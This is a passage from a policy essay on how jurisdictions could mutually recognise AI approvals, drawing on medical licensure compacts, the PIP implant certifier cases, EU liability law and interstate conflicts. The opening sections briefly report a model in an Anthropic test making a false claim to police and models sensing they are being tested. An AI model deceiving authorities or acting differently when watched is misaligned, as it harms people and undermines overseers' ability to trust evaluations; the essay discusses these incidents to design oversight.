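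The case for automatic suspension is stronger for AI than for physicians, because a fault in one copy of a model is probably present in every copy. Boards need 90 days to investigate Paul because they have to find witnesses and hear his side. Other jurisdictions can run the failing test on the same version within days, so an automatic ten-day suspension, renewable if the fault reappears, would usually be long enough. Harder cases take longer; the British institute published its replay of the Mythos 5 attack more than two months after the event.

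A member could abuse automatic suspensions to keep out a foreign competitor. The agreement should therefore extend a suspension to other members only if the member that issued it files records that let them reproduce the fault. A member whose suspensions the others repeatedly overturn could lose the right to trigger automatic suspensions but keep its power to act at home. Members will also need evidence that companies keep abroad. A subpoena from one member of the physician compact is enforceable in the others, and an AI agreement could get the same result by requiring companies to hand over test records as a condition of approval.

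### Suspending a version, a system or a developer

A suspension should cover whatever the evidence shows to be faulty.

| Source of the fault | What to suspend | Who carries it out | What other members do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer's setup, such as permission to make payments without a check | That deployer's system | The deployer | Look for systems with a similar setup |
| The model's own behavior | The version, and every system built on it for the affected use | The developer, or each deployer with its own copy | Suspend automatically for a short period |
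| The developer's conduct, such as hiding faults or reporting them late | New approvals for that developer | The regulators | Keep approved products running unless there is evidence against them |

A sensible suspension order would cover the faulty version of a model and any version derived from it, until the developer shows that the derived version behaves differently. Mythos 5.1 behaved far better than Mythos 5 in the British scenarios, so an order against everything called Mythos would have removed the safer model along with the dangerous one. An order against a single file hash would cover too little, because the developer could retrain the model slightly and release it the next day with the same fault.

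The Philadelphia case involved all three sources. Anthropic's test setup let a model act on live websites, the model was willing to make a false claim to the police, and the company took ten weeks to notice. Suspending Haiku 4.5 in a hospital that used it to summarize notes would not have protected anyone in Philadelphia. Stopping the tests was more urgent, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A regulator might also have required more frequent reviews of test records, but would have had grounds to freeze new approvals only if the company kept detecting such incidents late.

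Regulators should rarely withdraw approval from all of a developer's products, since that would shut down services in hospitals, banks and schools that had done nothing wrong. A threat to freeze new approvals is more believable because the penalty is smaller.

### Checking that the fix worked

When Ohio lifts every restriction on Dana's license, she can work in the other states again, but Paul has to wait for each board to restore the license it issued. If 20 jurisdictions each checked a repaired AI system, they would bring back the duplicate reviews that mutual recognition was supposed to end. One jurisdiction should verify the fix, and the others should restore the system's permission automatically unless they give written reasons for refusing within a set time.

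The number of tests needed to confirm a fix depends on how rare the fault was. If a model misbehaved in 1 percent of runs and the repaired version then passes 300 in a row, regulators can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is now below 1 percent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a fault that appeared once in 10,000 runs, the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean runs. A system with a million uses a day could pass that test and still go wrong up to 100 times a day. For rare faults, no practical amount of testing before release can show that a fix worked.

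The failed test is also too easy to pass a second time, because a developer can train the model on that very situation. Another jurisdiction should write new tests that the developer has not seen. Even these may not be enough if the model suspects it is being tested, as the newer Anthropic models often did in the British scenarios. Regulators could then return the system to a small share of users and read the records for a few weeks before restoring it everywhere. This matters for a fix like the one in the Philadelphia case, where Anthropic said, according to Fortune, that it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood" of further misbehavior. Retraining can do that, but it does not guarantee that the problem is fixed.

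The register should keep an AI system's entry after the system returns to use, because a faulty version stays faulty and a hospital may still be running it on its own server years later. The next regulator to encounter that version will need to know about the fault. The nursing compact does delete information from its database when the law of the state that contributed it requires this, and a nurse who has recovered may well deserve a clean record.

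## Deciding who answers for harm

Checking a repaired system protects its future users, but the people it has already hurt may want compensation. Four parties might owe it. The practitioner or producer made the mistake or built the faulty product. The employer or deployer put the practitioner or product to work. A certifier vouched for the person or product, and a regulator relied on the certifier instead of checking for itself. Under a recognition agreement the certifier is often in another jurisdiction, and victims usually find it much harder to recover money from a certifier or a regulator than from the first two.

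### What compacts leave to state law

Suppose Dana, the Ohio nurse, recommended a dangerous dose of insulin by video, and her Tennessee patient ended up in a coma. Under the nursing compact, he can sue her in Tennessee under Tennessee law, including any cap on damages there, much as if she worked in Nashville. The physician compact follows the same principle. Under its text, as it appears in the Massachusetts House of Representatives bill, medicine is practiced wherever the patient is during the encounter. A state that joins therefore admits out-of-state clinicians without adopting their home states' malpractice rules.

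Compacts otherwise contain little about malpractice. NCSBN's text has no malpractice clause. The dental compact in the Arizona Senate bill leaves the matter to "any other applicable state laws" and does not limit where a patient may sue. The clinic may also have to pay, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work. The drafters could leave these matters out because every state already had developed malpractice law. Few jurisdictions have comparable law for harm done by AI systems, so an AI agreement with the same omissions would leave victims with much less legal recourse.

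The patient would have little hope of recovering anything from Ohio, even if its board had licensed Dana carelessly. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a private person cannot sue a state in another state's courts unless the state being sued consents. The patient would therefore have to sue in Ohio, where a statute protects the state against claims over licensing unless it had a special relationship with the person harmed. A Tennessee patient who had never dealt with Ohio's board would be very unlikely to show one.

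All three compacts also protect the people who run their joint commissions. Staff are immune from suit for mistakes made in the course of their work, except for intentional, willful or wanton misconduct, and the nursing and dental commissions must pay for their defense and for any judgment against them. Anyone suing the nursing commission itself must do so where it has its main office. This protection does patients little harm, because the nursing commission writes rules but does not approve nurses. An AI commission that approved systems for 20 jurisdictions would make the decision they all relied on, so copying the clause would protect the people whose carelessness could do the most damage.

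American law offers a compromise. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine argued that federal officials had licensed it without the test data the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the government's immunity covers officials' judgment but not their failure to take mandatory steps. An AI agreement could list the steps every assessor must take, such as confirming which model version it tested, and allow claims against any that skipped one.

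### How TÜV Rheinland missed the wrong silicone

Private certifiers usually have no sovereign immunity. The most extensive litigation against one concerns breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). The German certifier TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in 1997, and its certificates allowed PIP to sell throughout the EU. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a silicone gel other than the one in its approved design. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. Before each one, PIP switched back to the approved gel and hid the evidence, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

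French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation that month. French judges capped the payout from its insurer at €3 million, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. One of the French cases against TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, had more than 8,500 opposing parties. Split equally, €3 million would have given each about €350, so TÜV Rheinland was the only defendant likely to be able to pay.

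Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a certifier. That court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the certifier must do whatever is necessary to fulfill its duties.

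The court also held that the role of certifiers is to protect the people who end up using the devices, but it left each country to decide whether a careless certifier owes those people money. The only limits are that national rules must treat such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible to win.

National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the established facts showed no breach by TÜV Rheinland. In 2020 it heard a health insurer's claim for €50,287 for operations to remove 26 women's implants. It ruled that the women could not rely on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP, since PIP had bought the certification to get its products onto the market. But it also ruled that German device law aims to protect patients, so a careless certifier could owe them damages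 even without a contract. It sent the case back to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had rejected the claim.

A commercial court in Toulon, France, found the certifier TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that ruling in 2018. In February 2021 the Aix court became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021).

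The evidence that decided the matter was close to what Schmitt had described. PIP's purchases of approved gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the mismatch between the gel ordered and the implants made was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. TÜV Rheinland had argued that finding the mismatch would have meant isolating one gel among many raw materials and allowing for old stock. It also argued that PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. The first argument is weak for 2004, because an auditor could have noticed without a complicated calculation that PIP had bought none of its main ingredient.

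The certifier also had other warnings. In a companion case, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) lists repeated problems with sterilization and complaint handling. Auditors from the French branch played these down and recommended keeping the certification, while growing steadily closer to the manufacturer.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) stresses that criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud and that its job was to verify procedures, not to test finished implants. Both points are true, and they explain why the civil courts asked what the company should have noticed and when. The Paris appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible only from September 2006, which excluded several hundred women, while the Aix court had held it responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In May 2023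 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but found both courts' dates inconsistent with their own findings and sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon.

An AI developer could imitate PIP by giving the assessor one model and customers a cheaper one. Server logs showing which model version answered each request would be the equivalent of the gel invoices. Since PIP, EU law has required certifiers of medical devices to audit manufacturers without notice at least once every five years. An assessor could compare an AI developer's logs with the approved version far more often, at little cost.

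### Victims outside Europe

Many of the women suing TÜV Rheinland lived in Venezuela or Colombia, which were outside the European system. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the Paris court's date limit had shut out many of them. The Cour de cassation held that people and distributors outside the EU can recover losses caused by the certifier's failings. It reasoned that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, inspires confidence in users wherever they live. The court also accepted anxiety as a harm, since health authorities had told women to have regular checks or removal surgery even if their implants had not ruptured.

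By this reasoning, a certifier cannot limit its responsibility to the market for which it issued a certificate. An AI evaluator in Britain whose report Kenya accepts should then expect claims from Kenyan bank customers. It would have to buy insurance and charge more, and some evaluators might refuse to let other jurisdictions use their results. These drawbacks are worth accepting if liability makes evaluators careful, but liability also gives them a reason to hedge their reports so heavily that no regulator can use them.

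The uncertainty has hurt victims. In February 2023, almost 13 years after the discovery of the faulty implants, an appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Other claimants lost for good that year, after French courts ruled their claims inadmissible. A recognition agreement could prevent much of this by stating what an assessor owes to users in every member jurisdiction and requiring it to carry insurance for users' claims.

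### Software under Europe's new liability law

PIP's victims sought compensation from the certifier because PIP, the manufacturer, had collapsed. Victims can more easily claim against a manufacturer that is still in business, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends that option to software. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. It covers AI systems whether they come inside a device or run on the developer's servers. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

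Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For software, a court also considers how the product behaves as it continues to learn, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects introduced by its own updates.

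A person injured by an AI system can rarely see how it works. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

The law covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so if a bank's AI agent sent a customer's money to a thief, the customer would need another legal basis for a claim. It also does not make certifiers liable. A separate proposal would have filled some of these gaps by making it easier to bring claims against careless users and developers of AI, but the European Commission dropped it in 2025.

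A directive takes effect through national laws, which member countries must pass by the same December date. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot invoke the directive itself against a company. Judges there must interpret existing law to match the directive, but only as far as the law's wording allows. For a while, two people injured by the same system in different countries could therefore have different rights.

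### One injury in three jurisdictions

Suppose a German certifier assesses an AI system that controls gas boilers over the internet. An American company developed the system and sells it in Europe through a Dutch importer. An Austrian energy company runs it for customers in several countries. The system fails to respond to an alarm, and Lucia, a homeowner in Verona, suffers carbon monoxide poisoning. The system reached the market after the new rules took effect, and Italy has adopted them.

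EU law lets Lucia sue a European company either in its home country or in Italy, where she was hurt. An Italian court would normally apply Italian law to the product claim, because she lives in Italy and the system was sold there, and probably to the negligence claims too, because the injury happened there. The German approval therefore does not make German liability law apply, just as Ohio's malpractice law does not apply when Dana treats a patient in Tennessee.

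| Whom Lucia sues | What she has to prove | Whether the approval is a defense |
|---|---|---|
| The American developer or its Dutch importer | A defect that caused her injury | No |
| The Austrian energy company | Carelessness, such as failing to watch for alarms, or a broken contract | No, but it is evidence that the company chose a sound product |
| The German certifier | That it ignored warning signs, if Italian law allows the claim | No, since the approval is what she complains about |
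| The Italian authority that let the system in | A serious breach of a duty meant to protect her | Often, since EU law obliged it to accept the certificate |

Lucia may struggle to enforce an Italian judgment in the United States, but the directive makes the importer liable when a manufacturer is based outside the EU. She can therefore collect from the Dutch company, which can then try to recover the money from the developer. If the Austrian company had substantially modified the system, for example by retraining it on its own customers' data, the directive would treat it as a manufacturer too. When several companies are liable for the same harm, Lucia can claim the full amount from any of them. If a car had injured her instead, she might also have a claim against the driver.

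The approval does not help the developer, because the directive excuses a defect only if the law required the feature that made the product dangerous. A product can pass the assessment for a certificate and still be defective. Whether the Italian authority is in breach depends on what it knew. Accepting a valid certificate would not be a breach, but ignoring an alert about the same fault in Austria might be.

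A similar injury in the United States raises an extra problem when the parties are in different states, for example when the evaluator is in Ohio, the energy company in Colorado and the victim in Tennessee. A Tennessee court can hear a claim against an outside company only if the company has enough connection with the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost part of a hand in an English company's metal-cutting machine. The Supreme Court barred him from suing the company in New Jersey because the company had not directed its business there. An Ohio evaluator that had never dealt with anyone in Tennessee could probably raise the same objection.

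The dental compact offers a partial model because it requires dentists who want to practice in other states to accept legal papers by mail in cases that the commission or a member state brings. An AI agreement could go further and require developers and evaluators to accept suits from injured people in any member jurisdiction as a condition of having their approvals recognized. This would cost careful companies little and save victims from an expensive dispute over where to sue.

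### Approval in exchange for protection from suit

US courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of care that a jury can weigh against other evidence, but some medical devices are an exception. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst during an operation on a patient's heart. The Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's premarket approval, its most demanding review, barred his claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a woman to sue over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through a lighter review, as substantially equivalent to an older device. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on the lighter review. Any protection from lawsuits over AI should likewise match how thoroughly somebody examined the product.

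SB 813, a California bill that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed a much broader exchange. The attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI developers' models and applications, and certified developers would have a defense against claims for personal injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year. Supporters of later proposals call the private certifiers independent verification organizations. A milder version gives a certified developer only a presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim can rebut with evidence.

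The best argument for the exchange is that voluntary assessment currently brings a developer little legal benefit and creates records that a plaintiff can use against it. A developer who knew in advance what counts as reasonable care would have a reason to submit to outside tests and fix any problems found. Juries would also not have to decide in each case how much testing a company should have done.

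PIP chose and paid its certifier, misled it for years and kept its certificate. If the certificate had also blocked lawsuits against PIP, women with its implants could have recovered nothing from the company even if it had been solvent, and their claims against the certifier would still have depended on which country's court heard them. Lawsuits also reveal facts. The French courts found the missing gel purchases in records from a criminal investigation, but many product faults involve no crime, and a civil suit may then be the only way to see the company's files.

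Mutual recognition would magnify these risks. California's bill could have changed the rules for claims under California law, but a Tennessee victim suing under Tennessee law would have kept her rights. If states agreed to honor one another's certificates and the protection from lawsuits that came with them, developers would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, and its mistakes would deprive people of their claims in every member state. Licensure compacts avoid this by keeping permission to practice separate from liability for malpractice. AI agreements should do the same and let each jurisdiction decide what legal effect an approval has in its own courts.

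A jurisdiction that wants to reward certified developers could use the rebuttable presumption but limit it to faults the assessor tested for. A test for cyberattack skills, for example, doesn't show whether a boiler controller responds to alarms. The developer should lose the presumption if it hid information from the assessor or kept selling a version after an alert about the fault that caused the injury. Certifiers should also carry enough insurance to pay for harm caused by their own carelessness, so that victims who lose a claim against the developer still have a realistic chance of compensation from the certifier.

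## Settling differences between the members' rules

Two regulators can fully trust each other's competence and still want different rules. Liability law can stay local because a court deals with one injury at a time. Rules about what people may sell or do are harder to keep local, because a jurisdiction that accepts another's approvals may have to allow something its own law forbids.

### A weak liqueur in Germany

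In 1976 the German company Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 percent alcohol. Germany required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25 percent. The European Court of Justice held in *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979), known as the Cassis de Dijon judgment, that Germany had to admit the liqueur because it was lawfully on sale in France.

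Where the members have no common rules, a country may still block a product if this is necessary for effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany relied on two of these grounds. It argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones, but the court answered that Germans could already buy many weak drinks and usually diluted the strong ones. Germany also argued that weak liqueurs had an unfair price advantage because heavy taxes made alcohol the most expensive ingredient, and the court replied that a label stating the strength and origin would inform buyers well enough.

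To block a product, an importing country must have a real public interest at stake and show that a milder measure, such as a label, would not protect it. Enforcing this test requires a court that both countries obey, which may be why mutual recognition has spread so little beyond the EU.

Licensure compacts avoid most of these disputes by recognizing the practitioner but not the home state's rules of practice. Under the dental compact in the Arizona Legislature's bill, a visiting dentist may do only what the remote state allows its own dentists to do. If Germany had taken this approach, it would have accepted the French maker as competent but still required the liqueur to contain 25 percent alcohol.

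### How a commission makes rules and loses members

Compact members still have to agree on entry requirements, reporting and fees. Each state in the dental compact chooses one commissioner from its licensing authority, and each commissioner has one vote. The nursing commission adopts rules by a majority vote of its members, after public notice and a hearing (rulemaking handbook, ICNLCA 2023). If all 43 members voted, 22 could bind the other 21 without any legislature's approval. In the physical therapy compact, however, a rule lapses in every member state if a majority of the member legislatures reject it within four years.

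The nursing compact's text is much harder to change than its commission's rules, because an amendment takes effect only when every member state has enacted it. Members therefore tend to deal with new problems through the rules, even when the problem lies in the text.

When states in the nursing compact disagree, the commission first tries to settle the dispute. If it fails, the states can go to an arbitration panel. Each affected state's administrator appoints one panel member, and those administrators agree on one more. The panel's majority decision is binding. A state that breaks the compact gets written notice, training and a chance to correct the problem. If that does not work, a majority of the administrators can vote to expel the state after notifying its governor, the executive officer of its nursing board and the other member states.

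A state can leave a compact by repealing the law that enacted it. Withdrawal takes effect after six months for the nursing compact and after a year for the physician compact. A departing nursing board must still report discipline that predates its exit. The waiting periods give practitioners time to get ordinary licenses, but they also bind a state for months to rules it has rejected. A state that left an AI compact because a dangerous product had been approved would need a safeguard clause to refuse that product in the meantime.

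### When Congress has to consent

The US Constitution forbids a state to make "any Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power without the consent of Congress. The courts have never applied this literally. In 1893 Virginia tried to escape a border it had agreed with Tennessee 90 years earlier by arguing that Congress had never consented. The U.S. Supreme Court held that consent is necessary only for agreements that increase the states' political power and may encroach on federal supremacy. It gave the example of two states agreeing to drain a disease-ridden swamp on their border, which would not concern Congress. It also found that Congress had accepted the Virginia-Tennessee border by using it to draw judicial and election districts.

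The case closest to a modern licensure compact concerned taxes. Under the Multistate Tax Compact, a joint commission audited large companies for member states. U.S. Steel and other companies sued because Congress had never approved the compact, though supporters had repeatedly asked it to. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two in *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). The majority accepted that states might bargain better with companies as a group, but said that only their power relative to the federal government mattered. It held that this power had not grown because the states could do nothing together that they could not do separately, each could reject the commission's rules, and each could leave at any time. Justice White argued in dissent that a scheme so complex and detailed needed Congress's consent.

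This reasoning applies less clearly to licensure compacts, because their commissions make rules that bind members without further approval, and members must wait to leave. The best defense is that states have always licensed nurses and dentists, so a shared system takes nothing from the federal government. Crocker (2023), in *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality*, objects that the Supreme Court reads the Compact Clause so narrowly that it seems to cover only coordination that would be unlawful anyway.

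A state that accepts outside approvals by its own statute, as Arizona does, probably doesn't need Congress's consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court looks for signs of a compact such as a joint body, action by one state that depends on action by others, and limits on a state's freedom to repeal its law. Arizona's statute has none of these, while an AI compact with a joint commission would have all three. Even so, the Supreme Court's decision on the Multistate Tax Compact suggests that states could form an AI compact without consent, because each could license AI systems on its own unless Congress displaced state AI laws. Their case would be weaker if the commission also made agreements with foreign governments, because the Compact Clause covers those too and foreign relations are mainly a federal matter.

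States may want Congress's consent to a compact even when they do not need it, because consent makes the compact federal law. It then overrides conflicting state statutes and lets private parties take disputes to federal court. But Congress can attach conditions or set an end date, so the states would give up some control.

### A life insurance policy in Colorado

A dispute over a $500,000 life insurance benefit showed the value of consent. In January 2014 Amica sold Martin Fisher a policy on a form that met the insurance compact commission's standards. The policy excluded death by suicide in the first two years, as the standards allowed, but Colorado law let insurers exclude it only in the first year. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, and Amica refused to pay his beneficiary, Michael Wertz.

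A federal trial judge ruled for Amica because the legislature had given the commission power to make binding standards. The appeals court then asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the legislature could grant that power. In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the court held that it could not. The legislature can let an agency fill in the details of a law but not make rules that contradict one, and a joint commission has no more power in this respect than a state agency.

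Amica pointed out that Colorado could have opted out of the standard. The court replied that an opt-out applies only to the future, so the improper rule would still have governed policies sold before the opt-out. The court also found it irrelevant that Colorado's insurance commissioner had a seat on the joint commission and might have voted for the standard.

The US Supreme Court was more favorable to compact commissions in 1951, when it reversed a ruling by West Virginia's highest court that the state could not delegate power to a commission controlling sewage in the Ohio River. It said one state's court could not have the final word on a compact. The Colorado Supreme Court distinguished such cases because Congress had approved the compacts in them. Under its ruling, the text of an unapproved compact remains in force in Colorado because it is itself a Colorado statute, but a commission rule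 that conflicts with another Colorado statute is vulnerable to challenge. The nursing and dental compacts also lack congressional approval, so the same reasoning could apply to their rules, though courts in other states are free to disagree.

The commission responded by adopting the position that Congress had consented to the compact in 2006, which would remove the basis of the Colorado ruling. It also gave way on the disputed limit, which the Insurance Compact's *Recommendation of Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict* (2022) keeps at two years unless the state where the insurer delivers the policy requires a shorter one. Two trade associations of insurers objected that exceptions for particular states would damage uniformity and raise costs. Their concern about precedent was reasonable, but this exception had little effect because only two member states had a shorter limit.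 The same committee set aside a second conflict with Colorado law, over separate prices for men and women in long-term care insurance.

According to the Insurance Compact's *Reminder* (2023), insurers did not have to apply the change to policies already on the market until October 3, 2023, almost three and a half years after the ruling. If an AI commission took that long to change one number, developers would already have replaced the systems the rule was written for.

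### Care that is legal in one state and a crime in another

Colorado and the insurance commission could compromise because they disagreed about a number. States have much less room to compromise on abortion. In June 2022, the Supreme Court ended the federal constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Performing an abortion is now a crime in Tennessee, with narrow exceptions, while Ohio and Colorado protect access. Tennessee also bans puberty blockers and hormones as treatment for transgender minors, which Colorado allows. The Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban in 2025.

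Suppose Paul, the physician with licenses in all three states, gives an abortion to a Tennessee woman who has traveled to Colorado, where it is lawful. If he instead prescribes abortion pills by video while she is at home in Nashville, the physician compact treats him as practicing in Tennessee, which can prosecute him and revoke his license. That revocation would automatically suspend his Ohio and Colorado licenses for 90 days, even though both states allow what he did.

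Colorado is one of more than a dozen states with a shield law, which protects people who provide or receive such care from other states' investigations and penalties. These laws typically stop courts and officials from helping with other states' subpoenas or extradition requests, and many bar licensing boards from punishing care that is lawful in the state. Colorado's law also covers clinicians in Colorado who treat patients by video in states with bans. This conflicts with the compact's rule that care happens where the patient is. The compact also makes one member's subpoenas enforceable in the others, and its text overrides conflicting state laws. No court appears to have decided whether Colorado must enforce a Tennessee subpoena about an abortion.

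The best-known clash happened outside the compact, between Texas and New York, which had not joined. Texas sued Margaret Carpenter, a New York doctor, for sending abortion pills to a Texas woman, and in February 2025 a Texas judge ordered her to pay more than $100,000. A New York county clerk refused to file the judgment. Louisiana had indicted her in a separate case, and New York's governor refused to extradite her. A compact would have given the states a body to discuss the dispute, but its commissioners could not have made the two policies compatible by voting.

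Compacts have held together by limiting the effect of one state's decision in other states. Under the nursing compact, a home state already applied its own law to complaints from other states. If Tennessee reported an Ohio nurse for helping with care that Ohio allows, Ohio could leave her license alone. In 2022, the year of *Dobbs*, the physician compact's commission adopted a rule that lets states end automatic suspensions immediately. Ohio and Colorado could use it to restore Paul's licenses on the first day, but he could not see patients anywhere until they acted.

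The social work compact, drafted after *Dobbs*, gives a member no authority to discipline a social worker for conduct that was lawful in the member state where it took place, or to demand evidence about such conduct from that state. This protects care for patients who travel, but not a video call to a patient in a state that bans the care. The dental compact's section on discipline has no such exception, and any limit that one remote state places on a dentist's privilege applies in all the others. Dentists rarely treat patients in ways that one state protects and another punishes, so the omission may never matter. In a compact for a more contested profession, the same clause would let the strictest state decide who could work in all the remote states.

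### Whether recognition lowers standards

Germany's most far-reaching argument in the liqueur case was that if every country had to admit what any other allowed, the country with the weakest rule would set the rule for all of them, perhaps "without the collaboration or even the knowledge" of the rest. German producers would then demand the same freedom as their French competitors. The European Court of Justice replied that a label showing the alcohol content would inform buyers well enough. That is a good reply for liqueur, because a buyer can read the label and decide, but a weaker one when the danger is hard to see or falls on someone other than the buyer.

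American credit cards show that the fear of states loosening their rules to attract business can be justified. In 1978 the Supreme Court let a Nebraska bank charge Minnesota customers the interest rate Nebraska allowed, which was higher than Minnesota's limit. South Dakota removed its own limit in 1980, and Citibank moved its credit card business there from New York. Delaware soon made a similar change to attract banks. Cardholders elsewhere could get credit more easily, but they lost the protection of their own states' limits without their legislatures voting for the change.

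Without recognition, competition can push standards up. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, because carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its strict emissions rules, and some found it easier to build all their cars to those rules. A developer that needs separate approval in each state has a similar reason to build for the strictest large market. Recognition of rules removes that reason, because approval from the most lenient state is enough.

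The usual reply is that a minimum standard that every member must apply stops the decline. The nursing compact supports this, since the states that stayed out of its first version pushed it to raise its entry standard. Nurses must also follow the practice rules of the patient's state, so a state cannot attract nurses by relaxing its own rules, the way South Dakota attracted banks.

But a floor protects only what it covers, and a commission that can raise it by majority vote can usually lower it the same way. The insurance compact's statute, *Interstate insurance product regulation compact*, guards against this for one product, long-term care insurance. The commission's standards for it may give consumers more protection than a named set of model rules, but not less. A floor also doesn't stop a lenient assessor from applying a strict standard carelessly. And for a state that wants more protection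 than the others, the floor can be the most it is allowed to require. Colorado, for example, cannot add a requirement of its own for a nurse with an Ohio multistate license.

### AI laws that demand different things

State AI laws already differ in several ways, and a floor can easily handle some of these differences. The simplest is a difference in how strict the limit is. Suppose two states test hiring software by comparing how often it recommends men and women. One requires the lower rate to be at least 80 percent of the higher, and the other requires 90 percent, so a system that scores 85 percent can be sold only in the first. The members can share the test, so that neither state has to test again, and set the floor at 80 percent, with a clause like the insurance commission's that lets a stricter limit apply where the employer uses the system.

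Differences are also manageable when a company can comply with all the states' duties at once. If Illinois requires an employer to tell applicants that it uses AI, and another state requires a way to appeal to a person, the same product can do both. The floor could include both duties or leave them to each state. But if 20 states each required a different notice, few applicants would read them all, so members should at least agree on one form of notice.

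Some states apply different legal standards to the same evidence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whether or not anyone intended it. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and under that law unequal effects alone do not prove intent. An employer can obey both laws by meeting the Illinois standard. The states can share test results, but a finding that a system is lawful in Texas does little to show that it is lawful in Illinois. In such cases the floor should cover the evidence, and each state should draw its own legal conclusion.

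A floor cannot reconcile the rules of a state that allows a use of AI with those of a state that bans it. In 2025 Utah allowed mental health chatbots under conditions that include telling users they are talking to a machine. That year Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI, except through licensed professionals, who may use AI only for limited support. If the two states joined one compact, a floor that allowed such chatbots would force Illinois to opt out or stay away, while a floor that banned them would deprive Utah of a service it had chosen to permit. The members could still recognize each other's evaluations of other systems and let each state list the uses it excludes.

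An exclusion requires a rule for deciding which state's law applies. The compacts offer a workable rule, which is to apply the law of the state where the user is. The developer can then block the chatbot for users in Illinois and keep it running in Utah. Location checks are imperfect, and a Utah user may continue a conversation after crossing a state line. A developer that makes a reasonable effort to block use in a state with an exclusion should not lose its approval in other states.

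The abortion cases are also a reason to limit the automatic suspensions recommended earlier for AI systems. If one state suspends a chatbot for giving dangerous advice, which would breach the shared floor, the suspension should spread to the other states. If Illinois suspends a chatbot only for violating its ban on therapy by chatbot, the suspension should stay in Illinois. Otherwise the member with the most prohibitions would control the market in every state, just as the most lenient member would if every state had to accept whatever one state allowed.

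Members' laws sometimes conflict. One state might require a company to delete conversations after 30 days, and another might require it to keep them for a year so that investigators can examine them. The company can obey both laws by storing data differently for users in each state, and the model's approval can stay the same. Conflicts are harder to resolve when the laws require different behavior from the model itself, for example if one state requires it to answer questions about abortion pills and another forbids this. Filters around the model may be enough. If the developer has to train separate versions, each one needs its own evaluation, and the states lose much of the saving that led them to recognize each other's reviews.

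## Measuring whether recognition works

Even if members settle all their differences over rules, they may still gain little from recognizing one another's decisions. Economists have mostly tested for gains by comparing places that adopted recognition with places that did not. Their estimates range from no effect to a moderate effect, and few concern safety.

### Nurses near a state border

The most careful test, DePasquale and Stange's *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (2016), concerns the nursing compact and uses survey records from 1990 to 2012 on more than 1.8 million nurses and other health workers. States joined the compact in different years, so the economists could compare the change in nurses' work after a state joined with the change over the same years in states outside it. They then subtracted the change among physicians, medical assistants and others the compact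 did not cover. If Texas built many hospitals after joining, for example, demand would rise for all these workers, and the subtraction would remove most of that rise.

The subtraction matters because the raw figures overstate the compact's effect. Nurses in border counties were about twice as likely to work in another state if their own state and a neighboring one both belonged to the compact. But other health workers in the same places showed much the same pattern, so most of the difference was probably due to differences between the places.

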